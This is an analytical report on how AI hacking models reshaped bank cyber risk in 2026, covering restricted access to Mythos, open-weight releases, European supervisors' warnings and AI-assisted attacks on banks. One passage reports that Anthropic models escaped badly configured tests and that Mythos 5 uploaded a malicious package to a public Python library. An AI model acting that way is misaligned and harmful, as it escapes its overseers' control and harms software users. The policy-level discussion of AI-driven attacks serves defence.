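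The case for narrow access is that each new user might misuse the model or lose control of it, so the risk grows with the number of users. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one such lapse in a year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. With 200, it is about 63%.

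The first reported lapse came even though the group was still small. In April, Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorised users had got into Mythos. FStech's *European banks to get access to Anthropic's Mythos ‘soon’* also mentions the report. Anthropic investigated, and there was no sign of malicious use at the time. But members use the model over the internet, on servers run by Anthropic or a cloud company, and don't receive a copy. If an account at a newly added bank were stolen, Anthropic could close it and limit the damage.

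In September Anthropic disclosed another incident, in which four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of code for the Python programming language. Restricting which customers could use the model would not have prevented this, because the mistake was the developer's.

European critics also complained that members knew about flaws that everyone else was still exposed to. Say a member finds a flaw in a common database program in April, and the maker publishes a patch in June. Until then, the member can put a filter in front of its own database, but a bank outside the programme doesn't know it needs one. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that selective distribution creates a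 "bottleneck for access to this power".

Anthropic and its partners had found thousands of flaws they could not yet publish, so those without access did know less. This harms a bank only if an attacker finds the same flaw, and none of the complaints above cites a bank attacked this way. Not every European banker objected. Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said in April that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

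A short period of narrow access was reasonable, since Anthropic had to learn how to check its users. It is harder to justify keeping the largest British and euro area banks out for months after admitting their American competitors. Both groups face similar supervision and attacks, and adding a few dozen banks to the 200 organisations with access would have increased the risk only a little. The US government may have had information that would change this judgement, but it has not published any.

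### Models that anyone can download

All of these restrictions depend on the developer running the model on servers it controls. They don't work for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone with powerful enough computers can run a copy of such a model without the classifiers.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most important example so far. The Chinese company released the model on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, an October article by The Next Web, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

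The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, but it still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. This fits Anthropic's explanation that hacking skill comes largely from general programming ability. A developer that left out programming as well as texts about attacks would ruin the product. People who download the weights can also train the model further, including on the kind of material that Moonshot removed.

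The 81% score can't be compared with results on other tests, so it doesn't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good as Mythos Preview was in April. AISI's network simulations would be a better way to compare them. But a somewhat weaker model with no safeguards may be more useful to attackers than a stronger one that passes their questions to Opus.

### How long the head start lasted

If the defenders' head start ended when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, its length varied greatly between groups:

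| Group | Earliest access | Weeks before 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing members, including JPMorganChase | 7 April or before | At least 30 |
| Organisations added in June | 2 June | 22 at most |
| ENISA | By 10 September | About 8 |
| Security teams that applied under the new rules | 6 October | 4 at most |

The security checks and the June order left the second group less time than the table suggests. Counting until November may also overstate that time, since criminals could have misused GPT-5.5 or other public models earlier if they got past the safeguards.

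The first members had access to Mythos for about three times as long as the 69 days that banks typically take to patch a known exploited flaw. That was enough time to search their most important systems and fix many of the flaws they found. A bank that applied in October had hardly finished setting up its account. For such banks, OpenAI's earlier offer probably mattered more than Mythos.

The head start was too short for much open-source software. Two days before Moonshot published the weights, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported. An attacker who found one of the remaining flaws might still have been able to exploit it.

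How much this matters depends on how many of the same flaws new models find. Suppose Mythos found 1,000 flaws in programs that banks use, and one in eight has a patch. If an attacker's open model finds 200 of them, about 175 will have no patch, and the attacker can also use the other 25 against banks that haven't installed the patches. If the open model finds only 10, about 9 will have no patch.

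Researchers could measure this overlap by giving Kimi K3.1 Pro the old versions of programs in which Mythos found flaws, without hints, and counting how many of those flaws it also finds. David and Gervais ran this test on six flaws with weaker models. A larger test would put nobody at risk if it used only patched flaws.

The fingerprints that Anthropic published in April could provide another kind of evidence. When attackers use a previously unknown flaw, Anthropic could reveal the matching report, if it has one, and say when the software's maker received the report and released a patch. If many attacks used flaws covered by the fingerprints, that would mean defenders knew about the flaws in time but failed to act.

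The most direct evidence for banks would come from comparing those that had Mythos in the spring with similar banks that did not. Mosk made such a comparison for technology firms. Supervisors could do the same by asking when each bank found its serious flaws, when it fixed them, and whether anyone broke in before the fix.

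## Demands by European and international authorities, May to November 2026

In May 2026 the European Central Bank told euro area banks to prepare for attackers with AI tools, but set no deadline. On 7 July it gave the banks it supervises directly until 31 October to submit a plan. Other European and international bodies issued warnings in the same months. According to the most detailed warning, banks could not solve the problem alone.

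### The ECB's warnings in May

In comments the ECB published on 13 May, Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its supervisory board, said banks had to become more resilient quickly. He said they could not rely on slow, traditional security processes while attackers were using AI (domain-b, *ECB warns banks to prepare for AI-driven cyberattack risks*, 2026).

Euro area banks complained that they had no access to Mythos. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* quotes Elderson's reply that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction". The ECB expected banks to assume that attackers would have comparable tools. The Next Web took this to mean that monthly patching was no longer enough and that banks had to check their contractors for the same weaknesses.

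Elderson was right about most of the work, because a bank doesn't need Mythos to divide its network, retire old software or shorten the list of people who must approve a patch. His answer is less convincing for flaws in a bank's own code, because weaker models are likely to miss more of them.

The ECB set no new requirement or deadline at its meeting with banks on 26 May, but it planned to raise the subject in its regular talks with individual banks. In early June Elderson spoke about the threat again and linked it to Europe's reliance on outside providers of technology, energy and financial services, according to Digital Watch's *European Central Bank warns banks to strengthen resilience*.

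### The letter of 7 July

The demand that carried a date came in a letter from Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, to the chief executive of every bank the ECB supervises directly. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) named no model and described a long-term shift rather than "a risk tied to any single tool". She wrote that AI made existing risks faster and larger rather than creating entirely new ones.

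Each bank had to assess what this meant for it and write an action plan with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. The plan went to the joint team of ECB and national staff that supervises the bank. An annex lists what the plans should cover:

| Area | Main points |
|---|---|
| Exposed systems | List all equipment and software, including open-source components. Reduce what outsiders can reach, and fix the outermost systems first |
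| Patching | Prepare for more frequent and larger batches of patches, speed up emergency changes and reflect this in supplier contracts |
| Monitoring | Watch access logs and network traffic for signs of a break-in |
| Suppliers | Find out whether they are ready to patch faster. The bank remains fully accountable for services it outsources |
| Older weaknesses | Assume that intruders will get past the outer defences, divide networks, and replace or shield outdated systems |
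| Recovery | Test backups and crisis plans against zero-days, destructive attacks and the loss of a cloud provider |

Most of this repeats advice banks had already received from FS-ISAC and others, but the letter's requirement that each bank commit itself in writing was new. If a bank promises to cut its patching time for internet-facing systems from thirty days to five by March, its supervisors can ask in April whether it has done so.

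Buch asked banks to review their formal risk limits, including those affected by more frequent patching, but did not specify how quickly they must install patches. A bank could therefore choose an easy target. The ECB's main safeguard is to compare all the plans, which should expose a bank that allows itself three times as long as its peers.

To make room for the extra work, Buch moved the ECB's annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027. This was sensible because the specialists who fill it in are often the ones who patch the banks' servers. She also offered to adjust inspections case by case, and banks could ask for more time to fix some older problems outside the priority areas. Inside those areas, she wanted them to deal promptly with weaknesses that supervisors had already found, for example in the 2024 cyber stress test.

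Buch also suggested that banks consider whether their lending policies still reflect the risk. A bank might, for instance, ask a manufacturer about its backups before lending to it, since a month-long shutdown could stop the repayments.

The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), calls the letter a "material escalation" of what supervisors expect. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) stresses that the ECB relied on an existing law, DORA. Both descriptions fit, because the letter set a date for each bank to answer to its supervisor without creating new law. The Bank of Italy followed ten days later with its request to smaller firms.

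### What is known of the plans

Very little is public. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro area finance ministers on 9 November, states that supervisors were assessing the banks' plans and would share good practices with the industry. In early December, Buch said the assessment was still under way, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026).

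The supervisors' annual review of banks gives the best indication of what they will find. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports deficiencies at 92% of lenders and poor supervisory scores at nearly three-quarters. The scores are more worrying than the 92% figure because they reflect how serious the problems are, whereas a deficiency can be an incomplete list of laptops or a backup that doesn't work. The article appeared less than three weeks after the plans were due, so the results can hardly include any improvement the plans brought about.

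### The European Systemic Risk Board's argument

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which includes the EU's central banks and financial supervisors, monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. It can issue warnings but has no power over individual banks. Its members rated cyber risk "elevated" in March and "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). On 25 June they adopted the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), which the ESRB published on the day of Buch's letter.

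Six weeks before the ESRB's warning, the Bank of Spain had seen no evidence of an immediate systemic threat. The two views are partly compatible, because a risk can be severe without being imminent. But the ESRB was clearly more alarmed, and it explained why in a longer note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (ESRB, 2026).

Software makers often get 90 days to fix a serious flaw before it is published, and attackers then need time to write an exploit and adapt it to a particular bank. Banks have long benefited from both delays. The ESRB wrote that the newest models could reportedly shorten this whole process to much less than a day, partly by working backwards from the patch.

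This can create what the note calls an "unpatchable" window. If a bank needs three days to test and install a patch, and an attacker needs ten hours to work out the flaw from it, the bank is exposed for 62 hours even if its staff make no mistakes. Rushing a patch is also dangerous. The ESRB cites July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused outages that cost the 500 largest US companies an estimated $5 billion or more.

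"Less than a day" describes what a model can do. Attacks have usually taken longer to appear, with a median of five days in Rapid7's data. A bank should be able to react within hours, but it would waste effort by treating every flaw as though an attack would come the same day.

Banks decide what to patch first by judging separately how severe each flaw is, how likely attackers are to use it and which systems it affects. This works while serious flaws are fairly rare. If a team can assess 20 a week and AI doubles the number arriving from 15 to 30, the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 260 after six months.

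The ESRB saw serious risks in every option a bank has for handling software flaws. If the bank patches quickly, it risks an outage, and if it tests patches carefully first, it stays exposed in the meantime. It can also fix the worst flaws and leave the minor ones, but attackers may then combine these into an exploit chain. This last risk is the most damaging to current practice, because a bank can rank individual flaws correctly and still give the lowest priority to those that are most dangerous in combination.

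**Shared suppliers and components.** Like the Bank of Spain, the ESRB feared that one flaw in shared software or at a shared supplier could expose many banks at once. DORA requires most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, which should help authorities find these connections. But the ESRB warned that a register may omit suppliers and components further down the chain. A bank may record the company that runs its mobile app without knowing that the company's software contains a free library maintained by two volunteers. Some firms are also exempt from keeping a register.

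According to the note, a rise in successful attacks is likely to overload the teams that respond to them, much as new flaws overload the teams that patch them. As with patching, speed has drawbacks. If a bank lets software disconnect any server that behaves suspiciously, it can stop an intruder at once, but a false alarm may stop salary payments. Waiting for a person to check gives an intruder longer to move around.

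AI lets less skilled and poorer attackers attempt operations that once required a team of specialists. It also helps defenders, but they have to keep services running, follow testing rules and wait for suppliers. Small institutions suffer most because many security costs are fixed. The ESRB also worried about countries without leading AI companies, since a foreign government could use access to the best models to pressure them.

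These five effects could turn separate incidents into a crisis if attacks became too frequent or widespread for the system to absorb. Payment and clearing systems are the weakest point because other firms can't easily take over their work. The note illustrates this with three hypothetical scenarios. In the mildest, criminals target small banks and crypto firms. One bank fails and the attackers steal or erase large amounts of data at several crypto firms, but the wider system keeps working. FStech's *ECB orders banks to prepare AI cyber defence plans* describes the others as state-backed espionage and coordinated attacks on payments, clearing and settlement, possibly made worse by misinformation. The ESRB assigned no probability to any of the scenarios.

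The mechanism is well argued, but the evidence for its size is thin. The note relies largely on developers' reports and on AISI's simulated attack, in which nobody defended the network. It was also slightly out of date. It says US export controls had effectively halted Project Glasswing, but the government had lifted them a week before the note appeared, although foreign members were still waiting for the newest model.

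According to the ESRB's note, when a flaw is in something many banks share, even excellent work by each bank separately won't remove it. This claim is narrower and more useful than the note's most quoted conclusion, that "no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists", which is true of almost any cyber risk and would have been true in 2025.

### The Financial Stability Board and the G20

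The Financial Stability Board (FSB) had been involved since May, when Anthropic agreed to brief it on the flaws Mythos had found. Australia, India, Spain and Italy all belong to the FSB, so a briefing could reach their authorities whether or not their banks had the model. The FSB can coordinate what those authorities do with the information, but it can't compel a bank or a software maker to act.

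In late August Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, told the G20's finance ministers that AI-driven cyberattacks were the top concern for financial stability. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) mentions Bailey's concern alongside similar warnings from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and China's top intelligence official.

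Such a ranking is a judgement, as there is no common scale for comparing a cyberattack with a war or a fall in share prices, but it shows how far concern had risen in a few months. In May, the Bank of Spain had listed cyber risk among the "emerging" risks, well behind the war in the Middle East. By 20 November, the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, said that AI combined with cyber threats was the worry that kept her awake, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026).

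### Why attackers may gain more

Four days before Lagarde's speech, the ECB published *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), a study in its autumn stability review. Jonas Wendelborn and three colleagues argue that AI may favour attackers, at least in the near term. According to EconoTimes' summary, *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), cheap AI agents make attacks easier to launch, while defenders make decisions more slowly, have to pay for the most advanced models and must follow rules on how they use them.

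Cost matters because it determines which targets are worth attacking. Assume that an attack costing $5,000, the BIS economists' lower estimate for Mythos Preview, succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The attacker then has to steal $500,000 per success to break even. If a $100 attack with a cheap model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, $100,000 is enough. So a much worse tool can still make smaller banks and their customers profitable targets. (The success rates are invented.)

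A cheap model that overlooks most flaws is of limited use to a bank, which has to worry about the flaws the model missed, whereas an attacker needs only one usable flaw. Aldasoro and colleagues also concluded that the difference in costs may favour attackers. They thought the medium-term outcome would depend on who has the best tools, who has the computing power to run them and what each side stands to gain. They therefore considered it essential that defenders adopt the new models quickly.

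Wendelborn and colleagues used benchmark results from 11 November to examine how fast hacking skills spread. On simpler tests, Chinese models had matched Mythos four months after its release in April. These models generally cost much less than US models, and users can often download and modify them. European models improved more slowly. Only the most advanced models could do the harder tests.

Defenders may therefore have had less of a head start against easy attacks than against difficult ones. By August, attackers could have had a cheap and effective way to exploit an old, well-known type of flaw in a bank's website, while a bank whose only weaknesses required a long exploit chain probably had more time.

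The study's data on actual attacks are weaker. They come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which records publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or affect critical infrastructure. It leaves out many purely financial ransomware attacks, which also threaten banks. The repository also widened its criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the later increase, and recent attacks can take time to appear in it. Wendelborn and colleagues acknowledge all these limits.

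The benchmarks measure what models can do, and the repository counts some of the attacks that happened, but testing the study's argument would require comparing how much attackers and defenders gained. Supervisors could get closer to that comparison by tracking, over several years, how often intruders succeed at banks and how soon staff notice them.

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion in September by different reasoning. He expected attacks to grow because defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. He quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that "all offensive problems are technical problems". An attacker whose AI agent crashes a server can try again, but a bank that lets an agent change its systems has to be sure it won't crash one, and needs several departments to agree.

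According to Martin's report on Chismon, software makers released patches at record rates over the summer, but by late September observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. This complicates the argument, as do Mosk's results for the firms in Glasswing. So far, then, AI had visibly helped the people who find and fix flaws. Most of them work for software makers, though, and a bank benefits only after it has installed their patches. The ESRB also expected defenders to gain the advantage eventually, but did not indicate when.

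### The European Banking Authority's recommendations

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for banks across the EU and coordinates their supervisors, covered cyber threats in its autumn risk assessment in November. Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026) reports that the EBA saw growing risks from cyberattacks, fraud and reliance on outside technology companies. The EBA's own announcement, *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures* (European Banking Authority, 2026), also described banks as well capitalised and profitable, so most should be able to pay for better security.

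The EBA recommended that banks:

- respond to attacks and recover from them better
- detect and contain intruders sooner
- carry out threat-led penetration tests
- share more information about threats

The advice on response, recovery, detection and containment covers what to do once an attack is under way. It makes sense if attackers are gaining an advantage in breaking in. But "sooner" is as vague as APRA's "timely". A bank that cuts its detection time from ten days to five has followed the advice, even though the intruders CrowdStrike tracked took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second system.

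### Are the existing rules enough?

Most of the authorities considered the existing rules adequate. Buch called DORA's requirements "highly relevant and valid", the Bank of Spain considered the framework sound, and APRA proposed no additional requirements. The EU's three supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, promised to clarify what they expect under the current rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

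They have a strong case on banks' own duties. If supervisors find deficiencies at 92% of lenders, the more obvious problem is that banks don't fully meet existing requirements. Another law would take years to agree and would take up the time of the same security staff.

The rules are less clear about speed. The ESRB points out that regulation requires banks to test changes and assess their risks, which can delay patches. Buch asked for procedures that allow rapid fixes "while maintaining operational stability", which doesn't settle what a bank should do when it can't have both. A bank might skip half its tests to install an urgent patch within twelve hours, then find that its customers can't make payments the next morning. Its managers need to know beforehand whether supervisors would regard that as a reasonable decision or a failure of control. The promised clarification could settle this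 without a change in the law.

Incentives are a harder problem. Adrian and colleagues argue that private firms have limited reason to manage cyber risk adequately, because part of the damage falls on others. If an upgrade costs a bank €5 million and saves it €3 million in expected losses, the bank has no commercial reason to buy it, even if it would save other banks a further €4 million. Supervisors can correct this by demanding more than each bank would choose. Where banks set the targets in their own plans, this works only if supervisors are prepared to reject weak plans.

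The largest gap concerns outside providers, which bank supervisors don't control. According to the ECB, these providers, many of them based outside the EU, are involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro area banks. Such incidents are more likely than others to affect several banks at once. If a hundred banks wait a month for the same company to write a patch, they are all exposed during that month, even though they may all be complying with DORA.

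European oversight of technology suppliers under DORA doesn't cover all software makers, and it doesn't cover the volunteers who maintain open-source libraries. The ESRB suggested using the EU's AI Act, which covers model developers and places extra duties on those whose models pose systemic risks. The Act could make developers test their safeguards more thoroughly, but it wouldn't require anyone to patch software such as databases.

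The existing rules are therefore probably adequate for the work a bank can do itself, provided supervisors enforce them and specify how quickly banks must act. They are not adequate for flaws in shared software. The debate was moving towards this view by December, when *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

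## Cyberattacks on banks after the warnings

Together, the four warnings predicted faster, more frequent and more synchronised attacks on banks. Little of this was visible over the summer of 2026. In the autumn, hackers who probably used AI agents broke into four South Korean banks and more than thirty other financial firms. They copied a lot of data but stole little money. British and US officials also reported AI-assisted attacks on many kinds of organisation that autumn. British officials found that attackers were using long-known weaknesses, whereas the warnings had mostly been about newly discovered flaws.

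### The South Korean hacks

The first break-ins, at South Korean banks, came to light on 30 September. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) calls them the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector. Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-developed penetration testing tool that can look for weaknesses and plan an attack largely by itself. Shinhan Bank said the attack affected about 25,000 customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). The data exposed at Shinhan included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits.

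CrowdStrike reported that the attacker had combined ARTEX with AI models from Chinese and US companies. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) does not list Mythos among those models. CrowdStrike thought the attacker might speak Chinese and be motivated by money, but in early October the police did not yet know whether the attacker was one person or an organised group.

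South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), counted 16 affected firms on 14 October, up from an initial seven. By 3 November it had reports of 40 incidents at 37 firms, with about 473,000 leaked records. Some of the increase came from further searches. Do Su-hwa (2026) reports in *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검* that the authorities were using the attackers' internet addresses to look for other break-ins, so some of the later cases may date from the first days.

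Only four of the 37 firms were commercial banks. Ten were electronic payment companies and similar businesses, and the rest included savings banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto exchanges. The thieves took about 1 billion won (US$745,000). *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검* (Do Su-hwa, 2026) reports that the money came from accounts in which small crypto exchanges, payment companies and online lending platforms pool their customers' funds. No individual customer was known to have lost money. For comparison, the Alliance Bank hacker in Australia moved about A$490,000 in 2023.

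English and Korean accounts of the same FSC briefing differ on which data leaked. The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026) reports that the leak did not include names, national identification numbers or bank account numbers. According to Do, it included all three, and the FSC had ruled out only more dangerous items such as account passwords. Do's version is more plausible because the FSC had already said in October that the stolen data included names and identification numbers.

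These hacks resemble the "synchronised" attacks that the Bank of Spain had described, but they may have happened in a different way. The Bank of Spain expected attackers to use one flaw in software that many banks share. A tool like ARTEX can also try hundreds of firms in turn and use whatever weakness each one has, so banks with completely different software can be hacked in the same month. As of October, the FSC had not established whether the incidents were connected.

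The attacks were also far from the "simultaneous, severe and prolonged" attacks that the Bank of Spain thought a crisis would require. The FSC's figures cover stolen records and money but not downtime. The banks' customers kept their money.

The attacks may have affected confidence in the banks. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell 3% at the five largest banks between 30 September and 11 October, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion. Fixed-term deposits, which are harder to move, fell by about 0.3% after rising for five months.

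The timing fits the Bank of Spain's argument that attacks make people move their savings. But customers also use demand deposits to pay bills and buy shares, and 30 September was the end of a quarter, when companies' balances can be unusual. A better test would compare the hacked banks with similar banks that were not hacked, as the American studies of deposits did.

### Old weaknesses, found faster

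*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC based this on incidents at organisations in several sectors where attackers had used ARTEX or similar tools. It did not say how many incidents there were, and it did not single out banks. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later.

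AI made the attackers faster, cheaper and more thorough. If a bank's developer left a password in an old test system four years ago, a human intruder might never look there, but an agent that checks all the bank's internet-facing systems can find it within minutes. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses themselves and thought the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

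Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's message had sounded different. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found flaws. Both statements can be true if the autumn's attackers mostly used old weaknesses rather than the newly found flaws.

If so, the main danger in the May warnings, that attackers would exploit new flaws before banks could patch them, was not yet the main problem. Faster patching wouldn't have removed the forgotten password. The rise the NCSC reported also began well before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so attackers did not have to wait for a downloadable model of that strength.

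The NCSC believes good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. South Korean inspections lend this some support. By 8 October the FSC had checked 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130 (23%) (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Common problems were missing patches, software its makers no longer supported, and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. It is unclear how many of the hacked firms were among the 130.

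But the NCSC can only judge the attacks it knows about. It describes these tools as noisy, meaning they send so many requests that defenders can easily notice them. An attacker who quietly used an unknown flaw once would be much less likely to appear in its sample, so "nearly everything" may be less true of all attacks than of those the NCSC saw. The NCSC also warns that future tools may be stealthier.

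In the United States, the FBI issued a public warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The warning describes campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, in several sectors of critical infrastructure. It is based on reports from victims and the FBI's own investigations but doesn't give the number of attacks. The sectors it gives as examples are government and law enforcement, so it is weak evidence about attacks on banks.

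Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the FBI did not name the victims or the culprits. A few days earlier, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators.

The FBI found that AI-assisted attackers quickly combine several minor weaknesses to take control of a system. It therefore advised organisations to first fix the weaknesses that lead to their most important systems, instead of working down a list sorted by severity. The finding supports a warning about such lists that the European Systemic Risk Board had made in July for the same reason.

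### Japan's breach reports

Japan had the largest increase in the published figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them, and the Commission's preliminary count covers leaks through unauthorised access. *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026) gives the monthly figures, and *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, gives a total of 2,094 from April to mid-October.

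| Period in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | 514 | 5.6 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

In October, the daily rate of company reports was nine times the spring rate and five times September's, but one attack can produce many reports. If hackers break into a company that sends marketing emails for 300 shops, and each shop reports the loss of its own customers' data, that one attack can add 300 reports.

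Such attacks on suppliers became more common. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a Jiji Press report, describes a survey in which MM Research Institute, a private company, counted fewer than ten breaches a month at providers of online business services until the summer. In November, these providers accounted for 52 of the 237 breaches of all kinds. One of the 52, on 13 November, hit the technology company Plaid and affected about 2,200 companies that used its KARTE service. The November total is much lower than the Commission's 830 for half of October, but the two organisations collect their data separately, so the difference does not show that attacks declined.

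The Commission's count excludes financial and telecommunications firms, so it does not show how many banks were hacked. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) mentions an insurer, Sony Life, among the firms that said in late October that hackers might have accessed personal data. Japanese banks could also lose customers' data through suppliers, such as a company that sends their newsletters.

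The Commission's figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. *Double Trouble* states that many of the breaches are "thought" to involve AI tools, because these are good at finding and exploiting weaknesses. The tools' abilities make AI a plausible explanation for the rise, but they don't show that it was used in these breaches.

### How much of the rise was due to AI

Investigators usually have to infer from an attacker's behaviour whether AI was involved. The FBI looks for very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the immediate use of newly found passwords. Sometimes the word "artex" appears in the traffic or in file names.

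Speed alone is weak evidence that an attacker used an AI agent, since hackers have used automated programs for decades. An attacker's reaction to failure is more informative. A simple program works through a fixed list of passwords or addresses, whereas an AI agent can read an error message and try something different. A tool's name is also useful evidence, but an attacker can change it, as the FBI points out, or copy it to mislead investigators.

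If a criminal uses a model on his own computer to write an exploit, then runs it by hand, the bank sees an ordinary attack with no trace of AI. The authorities were most worried in May about AI writing exploits for new flaws, and this is why that use is one of the hardest to detect afterwards.

Officials were often more cautious than the headlines about attributing the attacks to AI. Park's headline calls the South Korean hacks "AI-driven", but the article calls them "suspected" AI attacks. Do reported the same day that the use of AI was among the questions the authorities were still investigating. In India, CERT-In's October warning about stolen bank credentials described AI-assisted tools only as a possibility.

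Even a confirmed use of AI doesn't mean that AI caused the attack. If hackers carry out 100 attacks a month and start using an AI tool for 40 of them, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises from zero to 40, but firms suffer no more attacks than before. The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, and the Japanese figures show a rise in breach reports of all kinds, but neither source connects the two.

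Public reports can overstate or understate a rise in attacks. After a widely publicised hack, firms search their systems more carefully and find break-ins they would otherwise have missed, as the South Korean regulator did. But banks in Australia and the EU report serious incidents to the authorities, who need not publish each case, so some incidents may not be publicly known.

AI probably contributed to the rise. Investigators or officials in South Korea, Britain and the United States found attackers using ARTEX within about two months, and a cheap tool that searches many targets at once would produce the kind of attacks they described. But none of these authorities estimated how many attacks would have happened without it.

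The FSC could begin to work out whether the attackers or the defences changed more, because it knows which firms had security gaps in October and which reported break-ins. If firms with the same gaps were rarely hacked in 2025, the attackers must have changed more. This still would not show whether hackers had better tools or there were more of them.

### The November outages

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the companies and the government had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Skinner notes a partial exception from the same period, a cybersecurity incident that the Department of Agriculture reported in its systems.

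AI may still have played an indirect part. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching flaws that AI had found. Organisations were hurrying to install such patches, and a hurried patch can break a working system. The director's explanation didn't cover the failure of JPMorgan Chase's systems.

More patches can cause more outages even if a bank tests each one as carefully as before. If, to use invented figures, one patch in 500 causes an outage, a bank that installs 100 patches a month will have an outage about every five months on average. If AI triples the number of patches, the bank will have one about every 50 days, and more often if it shortens its tests to keep up. AI could therefore increase the number of outages at banks even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

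An outage caused by a faulty patch may look the same to customers as one caused by an attack, but the bank has to respond differently. It can often fix a faulty patch by restoring the previous version of the program. After an attack, restoring an earlier version could bring back the flaw that let the intruder in. Supervisors also need to record the cause of each outage if they want to know whether attacks are increasing.

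South Korea's regulator has since told firms to accept some downtime for security. In the inspections it ordered in November, a firm that finds a vulnerability that could cause theft or a data leak must immediately suspend the service and cut off outside access. The firm may resume an important service before fixing the vulnerability only if a quick fix is difficult, other safeguards are in place and the chief executive approves.

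This addresses the conflict between speed and caution more clearly than APRA or SEBI did, and it makes one person responsible for the decision. It also gives firms a reason not to search thoroughly for flaws, since finding a serious one may force them to close a service. The first inspections are mostly self-assessments, and the authorities visit firms whose work looks poor.

The FSC is also considering removing rules that keep banks' internal networks separate from the internet, so that banks can use AI for defence. Other authorities had been urging banks to divide their networks more. The two aims conflict less if banks replace the separation with strict checks on every connection. The task force that will examine the change is due to discuss such alternatives.
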